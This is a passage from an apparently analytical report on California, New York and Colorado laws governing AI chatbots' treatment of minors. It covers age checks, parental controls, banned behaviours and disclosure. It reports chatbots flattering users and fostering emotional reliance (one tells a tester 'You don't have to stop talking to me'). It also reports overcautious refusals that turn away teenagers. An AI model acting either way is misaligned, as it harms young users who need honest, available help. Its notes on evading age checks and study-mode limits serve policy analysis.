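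Adam's Law protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so it doesn't require chatbots to avoid these subjects. However, it doesn't explain how to weigh the harm a refusal prevents against the help it withholds. A chatbot that ends every conversation about sadness will rarely say anything dangerous, but it will also turn away teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

Careful testing also creates evidence against the provider. If a company measures one failure in 5,000 conversations and releases the chatbot anyway, it has a written record that it knew about the risk, while a company that ran only 300 tests may honestly report no failures. The duty to justify relying on public benchmarks discourages operators from doing no testing of their own, but they can meet it with a small private test. Until a court or regulator sets an acceptable failure rate, a provider's best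 protection is probably to choose one before testing and keep a record of its reasons and the results of every run.

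## Establishing a user's age

Safeguards for children work only if a provider knows which users are children or applies the safeguards to everyone. Adam's Law lets operators take either approach from 1 January 2027. California, Colorado and New York also regulate how a provider may establish age, and their rules are not entirely consistent.

### The choice in Adam's Law

Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator that chooses to determine users' ages must first use the age signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires phones and computers to send. If the signal isn't enough to determine a user's age, the operator must apply the standard in SB 976, the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. An operator that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the children's protections, which include turning memory off and a two-hour daily limit.

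The alternative doesn't remove the need for age checks, because an operator may change those default settings for an adult only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. The exception also covers only the default settings, so the operator would still have to take measures against romance, excessive flattery and emotional reliance in that adult's conversations. This would be less of a problem for a homework helper than for a companion app for adults.

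### How the age signal reaches a chatbot

According to CalMatters, the amended Digital Age Assurance Act requires the operating system to ask for the age or birth date of a device's primary user during setup. The account holder, who is supposed to be an adult or a parent, answers, and the operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads and launches a chatbot app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The developer receives it without a name or birth date and can store it with the user's account.

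Once a developer receives a signal of the user's age range, the law treats it as knowing that range, even if it ignores the signal. The same applies when the user logs in to the developer's website from the same device. The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing" information to the contrary, such as an age that a parent entered for a child's subaccount. The developer may not prompt the user to change the age.

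Nobody checks the answer given at setup. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone can enter 1990 as their birth year, and every app will then receive a signal that puts them in the adult bracket. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong. The signal is most useful when a parent sets up the device, because one honest answer then covers every app.

Few users will have an age signal on 1 January. Operating system providers have until July to let owners of existing devices enter an age, and they don't have to require one, so many owners may never enter it. Developers also have until July to request signals for apps already installed. The age duty in Adam's Law has no such transition period, so the example provider would probably need the fallback for most of its million Californian users in the first half of 2027.

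It would also need the fallback for people who use the chatbot only in a web browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the legislature's decision to drop a plan to extend the signal to browsers and websites. Open-source operating systems, such as most versions of Linux, are also exempt.

### The fallback in California

California's attorney general proposed rules under SB 976 in May 2026. They were not final in late November, when the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments, according to its page *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). A separate state office then has 30 working days to review the rules. If it began in December and took the full time, it would finish after 1 January. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) reported on 24 November that the law was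 still due to start on 1 January.

The draft leaves the choice of method to the operator but requires one that it can test and whose accuracy it can measure. Eichen and Leong list facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic techniques among the permitted methods. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains what the draft rejects:

- a user's own claim to be an adult
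- an age limit in the terms of service
- a payment method that minors can also use
- a face scan without measures against photos and recorded video

An operator must not make government identification the only way to establish age, and must offer an appeal to anyone it classifies as a minor or cannot classify.

Under the draft, a device signal counts as actual knowledge of age. A teenager can therefore usually pass as 18 by giving the phone a false age, but not by giving one to the chatbot.

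### Colorado and New York

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act also applies from 1 January 2027. It requires operators to estimate a user's age or age range by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy the Colorado and California laws.

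New York's S9051B requires an age check before an operator offers any feature the law calls "unsafe". The permitted methods come from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on addictive feeds. The final rules under that act take effect on 25 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). S9051B takes effect 24 days earlier, so it includes interim rules to cover the gap. Under the New York State Senate text, an operator must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The operator may accept users' own word about their age only when they say they are minors.

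From 25 January, an accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. The rules also cap the share of minors a method may mistake for adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the caps as 0.1% up to age 7, 1% from 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to evade it.

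The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) points out in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* that the final rules generally do not require a choice of methods, although a service that asks for government identification must usually offer an alternative. The interim duty to offer several methods may therefore lapse after 24 days unless the attorney general writes separate rules for chatbots.

S9051B requires companies to delete age data immediately after each attempt to establish a user's age, except data that other laws require them to keep. This duty does not expire. The SAFE rules require companies to keep records of the method used, the date and the result for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. If that requirement extends to chatbots, a provider could probably satisfy both laws by deleting the selfie or document and keeping those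 records.

If an age check is inconclusive, California's draft does not count the user as an adult, whereas New York presumes the user is an adult if every method offered was inconclusive and the operator doesn't know otherwise. New York's error limits also exclude inconclusive results. A method could therefore stay within the 15% limit by giving no answer for the 17-year-olds who are hardest to judge, and some of them would then pass as adults. Certifiers must measure how often a method gives no answer, but their reports don't have to be public.

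### Five ways to check age

The prices below are round assumptions for the example provider.

| Method | Accuracy | Price per check | What the provider learns | How a minor might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | Depends on an honest answer at setup | Almost nothing | An age bracket | Enter a false age at setup |
| Prediction from behaviour | Many adults wrongly flagged | Less than $0.01 | An estimate from data it already holds | Open a new account with a false age |
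| Facial estimation | Poor close to 18, good for older adults | $0.50 | An estimated age, and the image if it runs the check itself | Use an older friend's face |
| Identity document | High if the document is genuine | $2 | Birth date and often name and address | Borrow or forge a document |
| Cryptographic proof | High if the issuer checked the person's age | $0.10 | Only that the user is over 18 | Borrow an adult's phone |

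Facial estimation has a large margin of error. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six algorithms in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification*. On visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in a 2014 test, and errors were almost always larger for women than for men. An error this large makes it impossible to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds reliably. A provider can require an estimated age of, say, 25 and send everyone below that to another check. 40-year-olds then pass without another check, but many 19-year-olds still need to show a document.

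A cryptographic proof avoids much of this trade-off between accuracy and privacy. An issuer, such as a motor vehicle office, checks a person's identity once and stores a signed credential on their phone. When the chatbot provider requests proof of age, the phone uses the credential to compute a proof that the holder is over 18, without revealing their name or birth date. The provider verifies the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. The method excludes people without a credential, and its anonymity makes it difficult to detect when one adult's phone is used to pass age checks for many teenagers.

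Australia's government-commissioned *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concluded that age checks can be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suits every service. It also found that some vendors were preparing to keep more personal data than necessary because they expected regulators to ask for it.

ChatGPT uses several of these methods together. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that a model would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the times of day a person uses the service, how long the account has existed and the age stated at signup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Adults whom the model flags can appeal through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a selfie video or an identity document. TechRadar's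 *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version. These complaints show that the model makes mistakes, but comparing the system with New York's limits would require its error rate at each age.

### What a classifier's mistakes cost

Suppose the example provider improves its classifier until it catches 95% of minors but still mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would then flag 475,000 minors and 475,000 adults, so half of the people flagged would be adults. If device signals had already established the user's age for four-fifths of accounts, and the remaining accounts had the same mix of ages, the classifier would flag only 95,000 adults, but they would still be half of those flagged.

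This classifier may meet New York's limits, depending on which minors it mistakes for adults. If the provider's minors are spread evenly from 13 to 17, the limits allow an average of 5.6% to pass as adults, and the classifier lets 5% pass. But if it lets 5% pass at every age, it exceeds the limits for everyone under 16. It would meet them only if its errors were concentrated among 16- and 17-year-olds.

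In California, the classifier's flag probably can't override a device signal indicating that the user is an adult, because evidence that is wrong half the time is hardly "clear and convincing". The provider could still apply the children's protections as a precaution, but this would annoy many adults.

California's draft rules require an operator to let users submit further evidence on appeal, evaluate all of it in good faith and explain the decision in writing. Suppose 60% of the wrongly flagged adults appeal, along with 20% of the flagged minors. The operator would need to run 380,000 face checks, at a cost of $190,000. If the face check clears 80% of the adults, the remaining 57,000 need document checks, which cost $114,000. Staff might have to review a tenth of those documents at $5 each. The total is about $333,000, assuming that rejected minors give up after the face check. If the face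 check wrongly passes 5% of the minors who appeal, 4,750 minors regain access to the adult version.

Lost customers could cost the provider far more than appeals. If all of its revenue comes from US users, it receives $60 per user per year, and it would lose $2.85 million a year if one in ten of the wrongly flagged adults left. It therefore has a commercial reason to avoid flagging adults, although New York's rules set no limit on such errors. KGI argues for a limit, because a company under pressure only to stop minors will tend to choose methods that also reject adults.

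The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that operators with the largest user bases would spend an average of $82,707 on age assurance in the first year. That would pay for about 165,000 face checks at 50 cents each, enough for one in six of the example provider's Californian users. The estimate is plausible for such a company only if it establishes most users' ages from signals or predictions.

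### The dispute over privacy and anonymous speech

EFF's *Comments in Response to Preliminary Rulemaking on S.B. 976* (2025) call the law an unconstitutional restraint on all internet users' rights to speak and access information. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because people ask them questions they might not ask under their own name. Someone who wants advice on leaving a violent partner may give up if the service first asks for a driving licence.

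In its *Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, asks the state to hold companies responsible only for what they actually know about a user's age. That would spare adults from age checks, but it would also reward companies for not finding out users' ages. The device signal reduces this problem for apps because it gives developers this knowledge whether or not they want it. Browser users and teenagers who entered a false age would remain unprotected.

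In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favors a flag that parents can choose to set on a child's device. Ambrose says parents would set it once per device and chatbots would collect no extra personal information. California's signal is similar, except that every new device prompts for the user's age. An optional flag would not protect children whose parents never set it.

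The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also campaigns for privacy but supports California's approach. Its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) praise the draft rules for protecting both privacy and speech. Its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025) propose switching restricted features off for everyone and checking age only when a user asks to turn them on. S9051B allows a chatbot to work this way. An adult would then have to prove their age to have the assistant remember a diagnosis overnight, but not to get help with a spreadsheet.

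EPIC's proposal largely answers the objection about anonymous speech if the restricted version is useful. It doesn't help adults who want to use a chatbot that excludes minors altogether, since they must still pass an age check to use it.

Checking age with identity documents also creates a risk of data breaches. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age. A company can promise to delete documents immediately, but when an appeal needs a human reviewer, someone has to store them until the review. If fewer adults have to appeal, a breach would expose fewer documents.

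EFF also expects the Digital Age Assurance Act's penalties, up to $7,500 per affected child, to push operating system providers toward identity checks that the act does not require. The act's protection for good-faith errors weakens that prediction. A provider that has otherwise tried to comply is not liable for passing on a parent's false answer.

### Shared devices, logged-out users and other open questions

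The signal describes the primary user of a device. If a mother sets up a family tablet for herself, her nine-year-old's account on it also receives the adult bracket. The good-faith protection probably covers the provider at first. The provider's duty is less clear once the child mentions being in fourth grade, because the act doesn't explain when a remark in a conversation counts as clear and convincing information.

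A teenager may use a phone at home and a laptop at school, and the act is unclear about whether an age signal from one device applies on the other. One clause treats the developer as knowing the user's age bracket on any website where the user can create an account for the same service, but the next mentions only log-ins from the device that sent the signal. A provider can avoid the question by tying the age bracket to the account, so that it applies wherever the user logs in.

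Logged-out users have no account where a provider could record their age. The provider can ask them to log in, which ends their anonymity, check their age at every visit, which few would tolerate, or give them the children's version. Adam's Law doesn't expressly allow an operator to determine some users' ages and protect the rest by default. Reading the law to allow this is reasonable, however, because the SB 976 standard withholds restricted features from anyone not shown to be an adult.

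The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) noticed that SB 976 lets a company use age data to comply with other laws, while the draft rules let it use the data only to comply with SB 976. Read literally, the draft would stop a company that runs both a social network and a chatbot from reusing the network's age check for the chatbot, so the same person would have to submit a second selfie.

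## Protections for minors and parental controls

Once a provider establishes that a user is a child, California and New York require it to offer that child a more limited chatbot. California's Adam's Law does this partly through default settings that a parent can change, which apply from 1 July 2027. From 1 January 2027, New York's S9051B bans a list of features for minors that parents cannot turn back on.

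### California's default settings

Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator that admits children must set four defaults for them:

- no persistent conversational memory, so the chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single continuous session
- at most two hours a day across all the companion chatbots the operator controls

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The controls must let the parent adjust each setting and block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. The operator must also promote the controls, for example with reminders and tutorials.

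The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their conversations so they can continue them later, as long as it doesn't use the conversations to build a lasting profile. It can apparently also turn memory on by default if it has effective guardrails, such as a control that stops the chatbot from recalling earlier conversations on risky topics. But the wording is awkward because the general rule against memory has no age limit, so a cautious operator would leave memory off for everyone under 18.

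### Linking a parent

Adam's Law doesn't specify how an operator should verify that an adult is a child's parent. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent or the teenager sends an invitation by email or phone, and the other accepts it. The page doesn't mention any proof of parenthood, so a 15-year-old could presumably invite an older cousin or a second account of their own. From July 2027, someone posing as a parent could remove a Californian child's time limits, which gives teenagers more reason to link a false parent account.

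A provider could check that the person linking to a minor's account as a parent is over 18. This would stop most minors from using a second account to act as their own parent, but it wouldn't stop an adult cousin from posing as the parent. Asking for a birth certificate would stop the cousin too, but it would put off many real parents and create another store of sensitive documents. Where a parent manages the child's phone, the provider could instead rely on the phone's family settings.

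In ChatGPT, either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. Under Adam's Law, an unlinked account must return to the four defaults. Unlinking would therefore take an hour a day away from a child whose parent had allowed three, but it would restore access for a child whose parent had blocked the chatbot. The block works only if the operator keeps it in place after the child unlinks.

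Separated parents may disagree about the settings, and the act has no rule for this. ChatGPT lets a teenager link to only one parent at a time, so whichever parent links first controls the account. A provider could let both parents link and then apply the stricter of their settings, but then one parent could block a chatbot the other wants the child to use. The provider can't judge custody disputes, so it needs a way to act on a court order.

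Linking can also give power to an abusive parent. Adam's Law lets an operator withhold a crisis alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but it has no similar exception for the parental controls. ChatGPT doesn't show parents their child's conversations. However, the act preserves parents' right under California's privacy law to request a child's personal information, which might include conversations. A teenager who asks a chatbot about violence at home can't safely assume that the parent will never see the question.

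Teenagers without a linked parent keep the default limits until they turn 18. A 17-year-old in foster care may have nobody available with the legal authority to change those limits. The act's definition of a parent also excludes the parents of emancipated minors, whom the law treats as independent. The act still counts these minors as children, so on a literal reading nobody can lift their limits.

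### Counting time across devices

To enforce a time limit, the provider's servers need to record activity for the account and combine it across devices, because a child can get around a timer on the phone by continuing on a laptop. If a girl chats on her phone from 4:00 to 4:40 and on her laptop from 4:30 to 5:05, she has used the chatbot for 65 minutes. Adding the two devices' times would give 75 minutes, because it would count the 10-minute overlap twice. With a one-hour limit, the server should end her session at 5:00.

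The act doesn't define a continuous session. If a one-minute pause starts a new session, the hourly limit has little effect. The provider also has to decide whether reading a long reply counts as use and which time zone determines the end of the day. A child with a second account gets a second allowance, and the daily limit doesn't cover chatbots from other companies.

The act also makes no exception for a child who reaches the limit while talking about suicide. The provider could stop ordinary conversation but still show a crisis line and a way to contact it.

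### Separating memory from stored chats

A provider can store transcripts, which are old conversations the user can reopen, separately from memories. Memories are facts the software extracts, such as "has a chemistry exam in May", and inserts into the text the model reads at the start of a new conversation. To turn memory off, the provider stops extracting and inserting facts, and it can keep the transcripts unchanged.

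This design suits the rule for 16- and 17-year-olds, but it may not be enough for younger children. The act defines persistent memory as incorporating "prior conversations for use in future conversations", and its permission to continue stored chats covers only users aged 16 and over. A 14-year-old who starts a chat about a history project on Monday and continues it on Tuesday may therefore be using persistent memory. The operator could argue that it is still the same conversation, but it would be safer to let the child read the old chat without continuing it.

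California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety or for the user's preferences, so an operator may remember that a child talked about self-harm last week. New York's law bars the use of health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago, and has no safety exception. Using the child's disclosure in a later conversation might therefore protect the child but violate New York's law. New York's attorney general can write rules under the act and could resolve this conflict.

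### What the chatbot may not do with a child

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against fourteen behaviours, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Adam's Law (California) | S9051B (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Being human or conscious | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting it is human, alive or feels human emotions; deceiving minors about being a machine |
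| Relationships | Romantic interest; claiming special understanding based on a unique relationship | Claiming a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; other simulated companionship or deceptive features that the attorney general identifies |
| Praise | Excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotions | Encouraging reliance on it for emotional support | Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions |
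| Opinions | No specific limit | Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks |
| Personal information | Memory off by default | Using health or personal matters from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session |
| Dangerous behaviour | Encouraging self-harm, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse |
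| Secrecy and outside help | Discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a concern; encouraging a child to evade controls or hide use | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help |
| Sexual content | Obscene or child sexual abuse material; depicting the child or others in it | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
| Engagement | Discouraging breaks or urging frequent return | Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
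| Money | Soliciting spending to maintain the relationship; advertising that breaks the act's rules | No specific limit |
| Health care | Diagnosis or treatment, except by a regulated medical device | No specific limit |

New York's list affects more ordinary uses. The law covers suggestions that a chatbot is a real or fictional human character, which could include playing Abraham Lincoln for a pupil's history project. A chatbot that introduces itself as the pupil's tutor may be claiming a professional relationship.

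New York's standard is also stricter than California's duty to take reasonable measures. It prohibits providing a feature that generates such a reply "at any point" in an interaction, so a single transcript could be evidence of a violation, as it would have been under California's vetoed AB 1064. However, a court might require more than one stray sentence as proof of a design feature.

### Praising a pupil's essay

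Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for comments on an essay about *Macbeth*. The second paragraph uses a quotation well, but the introduction has no argument. The chatbot could reply, "This is brilliant. You're a gifted writer, and your teacher will love it." Or it could reply, "The second paragraph works well because the quotation supports your claim. The introduction doesn't yet tell the reader what you're arguing."

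The first reply probably fails in both states. In California it would fail because the praise is out of proportion to the essay, though the same praise for an outstanding essay might be acceptable. The second reply passes in California and should pass in New York, since accurate, specific praise isn't flattery in the ordinary sense.

A chatbot that says "Great start!" before criticizing a weak essay is harder to judge under New York's law than one that overpraises the essay, because the law doesn't define flattery or mention proportion. In *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) asks whether even "That's a smart question" could be prohibited. An earlier State Senate draft covered only replies that put flattery above the user's safety. Under that draft, even overpraising the essay would probably have been lawful, since such praise rarely endangers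 anyone.

Adding "I think" to the second reply creates another problem, because New York also bars replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A provider can leave out the phrase without losing useful feedback, but avoiding an opinion is harder when the pupil asks which of two endings is better.

According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, California's June draft defined its term to cover validation that was meant to increase engagement and was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. This would have been difficult to prove about a single essay comment. The enacted wording is easier to apply, although people will disagree about what is proportionate.

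### Enforcing the limits

The easiest method is a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the user's first message. For schoolwork, it could tell the model to name a specific strength and weakness and never to rate the pupil's talent. Engineers can change the prompt in minutes, but the model may follow it less reliably as a conversation grows longer.

A provider can also train a separate model for minors on examples of proportionate feedback. This could make the behaviour more consistent, but the provider would then have two models to test and update. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, OpenAI's teen product is a combination of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that belong or seem to belong to teenagers.

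An output filter uses a classifier to score each reply for flattery before the user sees it, and the system sends any reply above the threshold back to the model for rewriting. The classifier needs the user's essay as well as the reply as input, because whether praise is proportionate depends on the essay. The filter also adds a delay, because the system must hold back text until it has been checked.

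If minors account for 5% of the example provider's conversations and each conversation has ten replies, the filter checks 50 million replies a week. At 1,000 tokens per check and $0.10 per million tokens for a small model, the filter costs $5,000 a week, or about $260,000 a year. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it sends about 500,000 back for rewriting each week. A sensible provider would start with the system prompt and use the filter to catch harmful replies that the prompt doesn't prevent.

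### What companies offer and what tests found

OpenAI announced a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). Parents who link an account can turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation, and can set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. But by default, memory is on in most places and quiet hours are off, and OpenAI's help page lists no session or daily limit. Unless OpenAI excludes minors in California, it will have to change these settings there by July 2027.

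The committee analysis describes the other companies' measures mostly from 2025 announcements. Meta announced chat summaries for parents, daily time limits, and restrictions on sensitive topics and on which chatbots teenagers can use. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those for chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Google strengthened its Gemini chatbot's content rules for teenagers and added lessons on responsible use. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a ban on users under 18. If it keeps out minors in California, it avoids the rules on defaults and parental controls.

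The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Others were easy to bypass, such as the study hours parents can schedule, when ChatGPT should guide a pupil toward an answer instead of giving it. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a pupil could leave this mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. ChatGPT also offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during study hours.

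The limits on friendship are harder to enforce. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had identified cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model. Yet when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Fowler reports no improvement in conversations about friendship after the launch. Teenagers can also turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, as the Youth AI Safety Institute notes, which may make excessive praise more likely.

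OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The test doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers see such replies, because the institute chose the prompts. But being able to leave study hours by deleting a prefix is a design flaw regardless of the prompts used.

In November 2025, Zhu tested OpenAI's parental controls for the Family Online Safety Institute using a simulated teen account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. OpenAI has since replaced the version Zhu tested. Consumer Reports pointed out that children could avoid the controls by opening a new account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

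The number of families that link accounts is unclear, and OpenAI's help page gives no figure. Adam's Law requires operators to promote parental controls but not to report how many parents use them. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. An operator could pass this test even if few parents ever open the settings, so the strict defaults matter more than the controls.

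### Consent for children under 13

Under the Federal Trade Commission's rule implementing the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a provider must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information if its service is directed at children under 13 or it actually knows the user is under 13. An account name or a device identifier can count as personal information, so a chatbot with accounts will almost always need this consent.

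The COPPA rule accepts several ways to verify a parent, including a signed form, a payment card transaction, a video call with trained staff and a check of an identity document. A company that doesn't disclose the child's information to others can use email with a further confirmation step. An invitation like ChatGPT's would therefore need at least that step to count as COPPA consent.

Since April 2026, companies have also needed separate consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission has said that disclosing information to train AI is not integral. This affects app companies that rent their models, because their suppliers may want to train on the conversations.

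ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so OpenAI doesn't need parental consent under COPPA unless it knows that a younger child is using the service. California's age signal makes this position harder to maintain, because a provider that receives an "under 13" signal probably also has actual knowledge under COPPA, and must then obtain consent or close the account. Parental consent doesn't override the state laws, so a parent in New York can't authorise a chatbot to flatter their child.

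### Advertising and children's data

From July 2027, Adam's Law bars operators from selling children's personal information and from showing children advertising based on their activity on other companies' services. Operators also may not use personal information from a child's conversation to target advertising. They may still show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, rough location, device or expressed interest in a product during the session.

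If a boy asks which running shoes suit wide feet, the operator may show him an advertisement for shoes but may not record his interest in them in an advertising profile. If he adds that his teammates mock his weight, the operator may not use that remark to advertise a diet. The software therefore has to separate the product request from the personal remark, even when both are in the same sentence.

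With specific exceptions, an operator may use or share a child's information only as necessary to provide or maintain a requested service, protect safety and security, comply with the law or defend legal claims. Training a future model on a child's conversations probably doesn't qualify. To argue that training helps "maintain" the service, an operator would have to show that it needs children's conversations in particular. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for an explicit ban on such training, but the legislature didn't add one.

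OpenAI currently uses conversations from linked teen accounts to improve its models unless the parent turns this off. Adam's Law has no general exception for parental consent to this use, so the safer choice in California is to leave these conversations out of training.

### Objections and the case for the limits

Child-safety groups want chatbots to stop acting like friends to children. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill because the bill restricts features that simulate companionship. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the group's institute, told Fowler that teenagers are especially sensitive to these features because feeling understood is so rewarding at their age. In a Common Sense survey cited by Popular AI, 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried AI companions. This figure indicates how many children the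 laws could affect, but it doesn't measure harm.

Some groups thought California's bill was too weak. According to the committee analysis, the teachers' union CFT wanted it to ban programming chatbots to simulate friendship with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute asked for it to include parts of New York's bill. The enacted law covers romance and emotional reliance but still allows chatbots to be friendly.

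Industry groups expect vague rules to make chatbots less useful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued against an earlier set of state bills, saying that companies facing unclear duties may overcorrect and restrict access for minors or even for everyone. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said an earlier version of New York's bill would deprive minors of educational opportunities and impose strict liability (liability without fault). The enacted law leaves enforcement to the attorney general but keeps the wording that could penalise a single reply.

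The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that age checks restrict adults' speech. This objection also applies to New York's rule, which requires adults to prove their age before a chatbot may offer them a personal opinion.

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. The committee's staff argued that a state may restrict AI that operates on its own, because its replies don't convey a message a person wrote. A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence in a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. Even if the company has no speech rights in the replies, users may have a right to receive them.

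The case for the limits is strongest where they stop a chatbot from claiming to love a child or urging secrecy, because a child loses little without either. The case for New York's rule on opinions is much weaker. A pupil who wants to practise arguing about a novel benefits from a chatbot that takes a side, and a clear statement that the chatbot is a machine would address most of the risk of deception.

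### What the protections cost

If the example provider offers parental controls nationally and parents of 30% of its minor users link an account, it has 150,000 links to verify. Adult checks at $2 each cost $300,000. Ten engineers working for six months at $250,000 a year each cost $1.25 million. If 5% of links lead to a dispute that costs $20 in staff time, support adds $150,000. Including the output filter, the first year costs about $2 million, or 0.3% of revenue. All these inputs are assumptions, and the engineering estimate is the least certain.

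The time limits could cost more. If minors bring in $60 each per year, as other users do, the provider earns $30 million from them nationally, including $3 million in California. Losing a tenth of them would cost $3 million if the limits apply nationwide, but $300,000 if they apply only in California. The provider therefore has a financial reason to build the limits once and turn them on only where a state requires them.

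## What the chatbot must disclose and what the company may claim

Several laws require a provider to tell adults as well as children that they are talking to a machine, whereas limits on memory and session length protect only children. Consumer protection law applies to everything else the provider says about the chatbot, including its advertising.

### When a provider must give notice

According to the text on GovBuddy, California requires an operator to disclose that its chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is. The operator never has to repeat the notice to adults. From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to notify every child and repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", but it sets no interval. The three-hour interval in the expiring rule for minors would be too long for a child on the default settings,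 whose sessions end after one hour.

New York's Article 47 requires a notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that, whatever the user's age. The notice must say that the companion is a computer program that can't feel human emotions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The law covers only systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The provider of a general assistant that never asks such questions can argue that the law doesn't cover it.

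Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, also regulates the chatbot's replies. Tobey and colleagues single out the law because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user. Several other states have this rule only for minors.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a chatbot so that people learn no later than their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat one prominent notice as enough in most cases, but call for periodic reminders in riskier contexts, such as companion apps, health or financial advice, and conversations with children or people in distress. A general assistant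 has conversations of all these kinds, so its provider can't safely rely on a single notice for everyone.

| Law | Notice | Repetition and further duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, adults | If a reasonable person would be misled | None |
| California, children (from 1 July 2027) | Always, in child-friendly language | Periodically in extended interactions; reasonable measures against claims to be human |
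| New York, Article 47 | At the start of each session | At least every three hours |
| Washington (2027) | Clear notice that the user is talking to AI | No express claim to be human, to any user |
| EU, Article 50(1) | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Reminders in riskier contexts; an honest answer when a user asks |

### Building the notice

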